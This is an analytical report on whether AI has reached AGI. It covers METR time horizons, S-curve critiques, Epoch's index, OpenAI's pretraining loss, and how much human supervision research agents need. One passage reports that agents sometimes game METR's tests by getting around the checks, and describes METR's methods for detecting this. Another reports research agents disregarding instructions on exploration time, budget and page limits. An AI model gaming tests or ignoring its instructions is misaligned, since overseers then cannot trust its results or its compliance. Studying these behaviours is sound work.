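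The evidence looks strongest for tasks 4 and 10. For task 4, Astra learned the ARC games quickly, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than grid puzzles. For task 10, formalising a Navier–Stokes proof is harder than much of what the task requires. Some judges might even accept the year's mathematics for task 9, if they count mathematics as science. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

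Forrester complains that several of these tasks describe superintelligence, and the scoring supports him. Marcus and Brundage would expect ordinary adults or experts to manage the first six, but a system that did all six would still fail, because it would also need two of the last four. Even if it managed the formal proofs, it would have to write a book or screenplay worthy of a major prize, or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Almost nobody can do any of these. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI, but failing would be only weak evidence that a system had not reached the level of a typical person. The bet's main merit is that its wording was public long before Astra, so neither man can quietly adjust the standard to suit the result.

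### Definitions and verdicts

| Definition | Bar | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation | Learn any skill as efficiently as a human | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Met in these games; not tested more widely |
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | An unskilled adult, across a wide range of tasks | DeepMind's ratings of 2023 and 2025 | Met |
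| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | The median skilled adult, across a wide range of tasks | No broad comparison with skilled adults | Not shown |
| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | The usual range of a typical person's cognition | A proposed test, with no published results for real systems | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5: 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new memories | Not met in 2025; Astra not tested |
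| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Benchmark scores, which don't measure this | Not shown; depends on real jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Strong on new games and formal proofs; no official tally | Undecided |

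## Has measured progress slowed?

An AI system that falls short of AGI today could get there in a year or two, or never, depending on how fast AI is still improving. By late 2026, none of the three main measures of progress (METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models) showed a slowdown, and progress on each had sped up at some point since 2024. However, all three are weighted towards work that a computer can check, and the time horizon has become very imprecise for the strongest models.

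### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores gave little idea of what an AI could do in practice.

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The participants generally get the same instructions as the AI and don't know the project beforehand, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new employees or freelancers. Somebody who already knew the code would probably be faster.

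METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which attempts each one six times while a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the chance that the agent completes the task.
- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2.
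- β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50% chance at two hours and a 20% chance at eight hours. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

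### The doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
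|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both sets of tasks, the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. The speed-up was harder to see at the time. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a doubling time of about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

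The table also shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so measured growth between the two models became faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change of 20 days in the doubling time could therefore come from the change in tasks alone.

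### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including plenty that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

This didn't matter much when the best models had horizons of minutes. But Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the long tasks that its 12-hour estimate had a very wide interval, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the figure literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded test nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

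Cheating makes the problem worse, because an agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding a way around the tests. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a result. Misjudging one run hardly matters among hundreds of runs on short tasks, but at the top of the range, where a model fails only a few tasks, changing the verdict on a handful of runs could change its horizon by hours.

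The trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope.

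An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the chart. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI would have improved faster than the chart shows.

Equal steps on METR's chart also may not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) challenges the chart by fitting new statistical models to the same data. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones could be much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line shows that the horizon keeps doubling, but not that each doubling is equally hard or valuable.

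### METR's update of November 2026

METR replaced the saturated test on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is slower than the 89 days in METR's January analysis, but changing the tasks had previously shifted the estimate by at least as much.

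Astra's result also fits the earlier measurements. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon grew 3.3-fold in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling about every four months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only 24 hours. The comparison is rough because it combines two sets of tasks, and the human times in the new set are mostly estimates.

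Forty hours is well above Cotra's first forecast for the end of 2026 but well below her revised guess of more than 100 hours. Models released since Astra may have longer horizons, but her revised guess now looks too high. One very good result with a huge confidence interval was a weak reason to raise the forecast so much.

The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and the METR staff who graded the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

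Models may be getting better at this kind of work, too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and would have rated every model available a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks and no doubling time for them, so it is impossible to say whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding or started lower and is improving just as fast.

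### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's exponential trend. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Such a curve rises faster and faster up to a turning point, then slows and levels off. The fitted turning point is 6 June 2025, so by the paper's account the slowdown had already begun.

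Their result depends heavily on how they fitted the curve. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR uses the horizon's logarithm. A 10% error is 18 seconds on a three-minute horizon and 18 minutes on a three-hour one. Once squared, the larger error counts 3,600 times as much, so the most recent models determine nearly the whole shape of the S-curve. On METR's original tasks, the recent models had horizons of 94 minutes (o3, April 2025), 109 (Grok 4, July), 138 (GPT-5, August) and 173 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November). Those numbers look more like a straight line than an exponential, and the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

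The S-curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential. Ge and her co-authors say the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because METR's method isn't designed to minimise squared error. They present the curve as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue.

### Why early data can't settle it

An S-curve is almost identical to an exponential at first. In the standard version, logistic growth, a quantity x approaches a ceiling K according to

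dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

Dividing by x gives the relative growth rate, r(1 − x/K). When x is far below the ceiling, K, this rate is almost exactly r, as in exponential growth. When x reaches 10% of K, the rate is still 90% of its starting value. The table shows what would happen to a horizon that began by doubling every 3.6 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
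|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 75% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months |

If present methods could never take the horizon beyond 400 hours, or ten working weeks, Astra would be at 10% of that ceiling and the doubling time would have lengthened by less than two weeks. METR can't measure the doubling time that precisely, so its data can't rule out such a ceiling. The data can rule out a ceiling of 50 hours, because Astra would then be at 80% of it and the doubling time would have lengthened to 18 months.

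This is also why METR rejects S-curve fits to its data. It has seen no sign of slower growth, and when the data cover only the left side of a curve, small differences in them can produce wildly different ceilings. Ge and her co-authors agree that the data alone can't rule out either curve. They disagree with METR about what to expect by default, and they base their expectation on an explanation of where the growth came from.

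### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues think AI has improved through a series of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. Their second model multiplies a base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, by a factor for reasoning, which arrived with o1 in 2024. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

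They also prove more generally that if several equally spaced S-curves multiply one another, the product grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last one has passed its turning point. A long exponential record therefore doesn't guarantee that growth will continue, because continued growth might depend on new breakthroughs arriving in time. This point is sound and is the strongest part of the paper. But in the simplified version they analyse, growth slows as each technology matures, whereas METR's doubling time shortened after 2024.

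Measurements since then have risen above the first S-curve's ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best horizon in June 2025 was about 100 minutes, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that on the original tasks, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours), though the uncertainty was large. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

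The two-part model allows more growth. If METR's old trend had continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon would have been about six hours in July 2026. By then both parts of the model would be past their turning points, so neither could double again. The combined horizon would therefore always stay below four times the July level, or about 24 hours. Astra's horizon of a working week is longer than that. METR has changed its tasks twice, so this doesn't refute the model as clearly as Opus 4.6 refutes the single curve. But the slowdown Ge and her co-authors thought plausible for 2026 has not appeared where they expected it.

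### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of the problems at the top of METR's scale by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, choosing the values whose differences best predict the scores. When the best models get nearly full marks on an old benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rates of progress mean much.

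In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the index, METR's time horizon and two other measures. For each curve, the researchers fitted it to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. This is a better test than the one Ge and her co-authors used, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

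Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on every measure except the one built from WeirdML. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test couldn't determine whether, or how quickly, progress would accelerate in future. The WeirdML result is weaker evidence because its data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

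None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested levels off. A few could switch to a less steep line, but Epoch AI was asking whether progress had sped up and didn't test an S-curve. Its results show that progress was faster after 2024 than before, but not how long the faster pace will last.

Later results from similar indices differ between companies, but none indicates a slowdown. Google's rose steadily, while METR found a marked acceleration at Anthropic and a smaller one when it included every developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap between its estimates. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of its acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

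### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss has an advantage over both of these measures because models will not reach its limit any time soon. Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's code.

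METR's Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the record. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The loss is an average over single tokens, so the effect of even these small falls multiplies over a longer text. For a piece of code 100 tokens long, a fall of 0.022 makes the probability a model gives the exact text about nine times (e^2.2) as high, and a fall of 0.156 makes it about six million times (e^15.6) as high.

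However, the second line is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in Don't Worry About the Vase, but mentions a possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even though the model is no worse.

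An uncorrected change of this kind could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early line too flat, but it couldn't explain the sudden bend in 2026. The loss also barely moved between GPT-4o and o3, both of which came after the change.

The bend could still be temporary if gw is right that it came from a backlog of research and from scaling up several times with computing power OpenAI already had. Anthropic's loss has also been falling, according to the curve Kaplan published in December, so the decline isn't limited to OpenAI.

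Raschka thinks OpenAI's record confirms that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of time. A chart against time doesn't show whether the improvement came from better methods or higher spending. If the loss fell faster only because OpenAI used far more chips, the scaling law could still hold, but the next fall could be too expensive.

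Loss alone can also mislead. It barely moved between GPT-4 and o3, while the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to about two hours. Nobody can tell from the loss chart how far away AGI is, either. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### What all three measures leave out

These three measures agree, but they have a lot in common, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. METR's main tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. OpenAI measured its loss on code. Companies train their models intensively on this kind of material, so all three measures could improve quickly while progress elsewhere was much slower.

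METR found similar exponential trends in horizons for other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) likewise finds much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

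An AI can be much worse at some kinds of work than at coding and still be improving at them. If its horizon on such work is 30 times shorter but doubles just as often, it is about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at the current pace. If the horizon doubles every two years instead, the AI is about ten years behind. We would therefore learn far more about AGI from measuring messy work over time than from another data point on coding.

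### How a plateau would look

A real plateau would look different in each measure, and each has its own false alarms.

| Measure | Sign of a plateau | What could be mistaken for one |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling takes much longer over several releases, on a test with plenty of unsolved tasks | Models run out of hard tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | New models from all the leading companies add fewer and fewer points | Models get nearly full marks on the benchmarks in the index |
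| Pretraining loss | Loss stops falling although computing power keeps growing, and ability stalls as well | A company concentrates on reinforcement learning |

Scores could also keep rising after real progress had stopped, if models learned the style of popular benchmarks or found new ways to cheat. This is one reason to keep adding unfamiliar tasks.

Even a severe slowdown would take time to detect. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. If the doubling time suddenly lengthened to a year, the horizon would only double in that year, ending at a fifth of what it would have been on the old trend. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the estimate. With measurements that imprecise, one model's result could still be compatible with the old trend a year after the slowdown began. With an interval like the one for Opus 4.5, whose top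 was only 2.3 times the estimate, the same slowdown would stand out after about six months. A slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 might therefore not be visible yet.

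## How much supervision AI needs in software and AI research

METR's tests measure what an agent can do alone, after somebody has written clear instructions and a program to score the result. At work, people have to write the instructions and judge the result themselves, and they often step in along the way. This human supervision has four parts:

- Specifying means deciding what the agent should do and explaining what a good result would look like.
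- Steering means answering the agent's questions and redirecting it while it works.
- Checking means finding out whether the result is right.
- Repairing means fixing a bad result or doing the work again.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to test whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data improves a small model. She has to tell it which data and which model to use (specifying). An hour later she may notice it is training on the wrong data and correct it (steering). When it reports an improvement, she has to make sure nothing else differed between the runs with and without the duplicates (checking). If something did, somebody has to run the experiment again (repairing).

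An AI agent can reduce the need for one kind of supervision while increasing the need for another. By June 2026, Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A figure for how much AI does "by itself" therefore means little unless we know which kinds of supervision it covers.

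### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finished tasks for its own researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

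OpenAI had explained its method in a September report. It sorted tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because AI tends to do best at tasks with a clear outcome.

However, the November figures also treat a task as a failure if a researcher made one small correction. In the September data, which ran to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. The overall success rate on those tasks was therefore more than twice the unassisted rate. (These hours are a person's working time, although Fortune described them as the agents'.)

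The November percentages measure how often agents need no steering. They don't include the time researchers spend writing instructions, checking results and fixing them.

AI agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The high failure rate is a little surprising, because a computer can easily measure whether inference code runs faster, and *AI as Normal Technology* describes efficiency as an area where AI has made rapid progress. One explanation is that an automated search can try a thousand changes and keep the best, whereas an agent working on a delegated task has to get it right without help.

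These differences make it hard to tell how much the agents improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If researchers first gave them only inference coding and later made 39% of the tasks monitoring, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, and its September report found a notable increase in monitoring. But the report also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. Models also improved considerably on outside tests over the same months, so better agents probably account for some of the gain.

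By October the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only supervising them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' bills at $23,000 a day.

Using AI agents more does not necessarily produce more research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that agent use at OpenAI had risen about tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, and sees this as a reason to doubt METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A shortage of chips could also explain the levelling off, since experiments need computing power as well as labour. Researchers might be running better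 experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor output. When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released only about ten weeks later. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

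### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. AI could still be writing most of the company's production code, because an engineer can direct a change without typing much of it. The figure combines steering with contributing, so a change that needed one sentence of advice counts the same as one a person wrote from scratch.

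Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research and development AI performs. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The increase means that people needed to specify less, but the measure doesn't capture how much they steered or checked. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

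| Figure | Share of what? | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours | The agent succeeds and nobody steps in |
| Google's 88% | Code changes | A person steers or contributes |
| Anthropic's 26% | Research and development work, weighted by human working time | Claude completes most of the task, with supervision allowed |

The figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be used to rank their agents by independence, even after subtracting Google's 88% from 100%, because the three methods can give very different results for the same team. Suppose a team has 100 equally long coding tasks, each of which results in one code change. The researchers do 50 themselves and delegate the other 50 to agents with broad prompts. The agents finish 23 without help and another 10 after somebody steers them, and people redo the remaining 17. By OpenAI's method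 the agents succeed 46% of the time, by Anthropic's they lead 33% of the work, and by Google's 77% of the code changes need a person.

OpenAI's success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the work they kept can't lower it. According to the September report, they still did most of the high-level planning themselves. Anthropic's figure covers all of its research and development, so it would fall if people kept more of the work. Each figure is most useful for tracking one company over time, and only if the company keeps the same method and reports when the work changes.

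### When delegation saves time

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued access to frontier agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. That is a large share to give up for agents that fail at more than half of their three-hour tasks, but an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time if people can quickly tell whether it succeeded.

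Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes every failure by hand. If specifying and checking together take c hours, delegating the task uses an average of

c + (1 − p) · T

hours of human time. This is less than T only when c is less than p · T. If the instructions take no time to write, checking alone must take less than p · T.

For a three-hour task, the limit is 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours, at OpenAI's October success rate. It was about 41 minutes at the March rate. For a six-hour task, the October success rate is 35% and the limit is 2.1 hours, so delegating long tasks can save time even when the agent usually fails, as long as they don't take much longer to check.

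If a researcher needs half an hour to specify and check a three-hour task, delegating it takes her 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours on average, a saving of almost 30%. If she needs two hours, the average is about 3.6 hours, and she would be better off doing the task herself. Specifying and checking are likely to be quick for code with a good set of tests. They may be slow for a claim that some training method doesn't work, because the only thorough check could be to repeat the experiments.

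The formula leaves out some benefits of delegating. A failed attempt often contains useful work, and if repairing it takes half as long as starting again, the limit for the three-hour task rises from 1.4 to 2.2 hours. The researcher can also do something else while the agent is running. Some tasks would never have been worth a person's time, so they would go undone if they weren't delegated.

The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, and each one later wastes 20 hours of other people's work. The average loss is 0.54 × 0.1 × 20, or about 1.1 hours per delegated task, most of the 1.4 hours available. Mistakes are especially damaging when other work depends on them. The day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on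 it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

There is little data on how much checking people do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. These follow-up messages only partly measure checking, because a scientist can check an answer against a textbook without sending another message, and one who doesn't reply may have given up.

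### The cost of reliability

Checking matters less as agents become more reliable, just as people don't check every sum a calculator does. But the tasks an agent completes almost every time are usually much shorter than those it completes half the time.

In the simplest model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, measured in human working time. If its 50% time horizon is h, it succeeds at a task of length t with probability

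p = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task it can complete with probability p is therefore h · log₂(1/p). For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |

The measured gap between time horizons at 50% and 80% success is wider than the factor of 3.1 that a constant chance of failure predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5. For o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a factor of 4.6. With gaps this wide, the agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% success could do tasks of only about two hours at 80%.

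OpenAI's data also depart from the simple model, but the agents do better on long tasks than it predicts. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. The October rate of 46% would then fall to 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found 35%.

Both results make sense if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. An agent may fail at a 20-minute task because it lacks a password or misunderstands an ambiguous instruction, yet succeed at a long but routine one. GPT-5's results fit this, since it always failed at some tasks near its horizon and always succeeded at others. Retrying won't help much on tasks the agent always fails. But someone who learns which tasks it always gets right can delegate those with little checking, so experience with an agent can reduce supervision even if the agent stays the same.

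Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that the usual horizons are a poor guide to work that nobody will check. If METR's curve for GPT-5 kept the same shape up to 99%, an agent with a 10-hour horizon could do tasks of only about two minutes at that success rate, instead of nine minutes. But this extrapolates far beyond the data. A test of 99% reliability would also need almost no faulty tasks, because even a perfect agent would score only 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

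### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam argued on 21 November that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exceed what agents can do in real work. He estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. When he matched the models, the benchmark horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

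OpenAI's published percentages support a figure of this size. Fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

Naam's estimate of the benchmark horizon looks too high, though. In a November test, METR found that Astra, which came out two days after his comparison date, had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for o3 and GPT-5, Astra's 80% horizon is seven to nine hours, about a third of Naam's 26.7. Dividing Astra's figure by 12 minutes gives a ratio of around 40, close to his figures for matched models. The ratio also depends on the success rate. At 50%, the same curve gives OpenAI's agents an internal horizon of about 2.2 hours, and Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is only 18 times that.

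In an addendum, Naam answers three criticisms, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure. A different measure can greatly change the size of the gap, as the calculation from Astra shows, but a large gap remains.

Another possibility is that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies. That could affect a forecast of how soon AI will automate research, but it can't explain why the same OpenAI model has a much shorter horizon at work than on a benchmark. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for its models.

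The remaining criticism, about impossible tasks, is more serious. A person can do nearly every task in a good benchmark, but some of what researchers ask for may be impossible for anyone, such as getting an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could never reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. If 30% were impossible, fitting METR's curve only to the possible ones would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 1.3 hours, and Astra's estimated benchmark horizon would then be only six or seven times longer. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the comparison is to that share.

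Task times may also differ because OpenAI's researchers, unlike METR's participants, already know the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a METR participant a whole day, and that alone would make the agent's internal horizon look shorter. OpenAI also counts every task that needed an intervention as a failure, while nobody is there to intervene in METR's tests.

Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. In curves fitted to the percentages for March and October, the 80% horizon also rose slowly, from about 13 minutes to 16, but the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling roughly every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tests. Impossible tasks would keep the 80% horizon low even if agents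 were improving rapidly at everything else. All these estimates are rough, because each curve has only two points and the mix of tasks was changing.

Naam is therefore right that agents at OpenAI need much more supervision than a week-long benchmark horizon suggests. But his data don't show that the gap is as large as a hundredfold, or that AI's usefulness in real research is growing slowly.

### Research without a scoring rule

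OpenAI's data mostly cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. In open-ended research, someone also has to decide which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a small test of this wider kind of work at Epoch AI. Six models attempted eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation.

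Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, looked at two research projects in much more detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents couldn't look up the answers, which were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the papers, after spending months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

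One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it received before. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web.

The people running the study specified the questions carefully but barely steered the work. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite of each paper.

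The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. But the agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

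The agents lacked judgement. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with ambitious hypotheses and dropped them after weak tests, which left them with dull negative results.

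More detailed instructions didn't prevent this. The team had told the agents to explore for a minimum amount of time, use up their budgets and keep to a page limit. Both agents stopped exploring early, spent less than half their budget for model use and exceeded the page limit.

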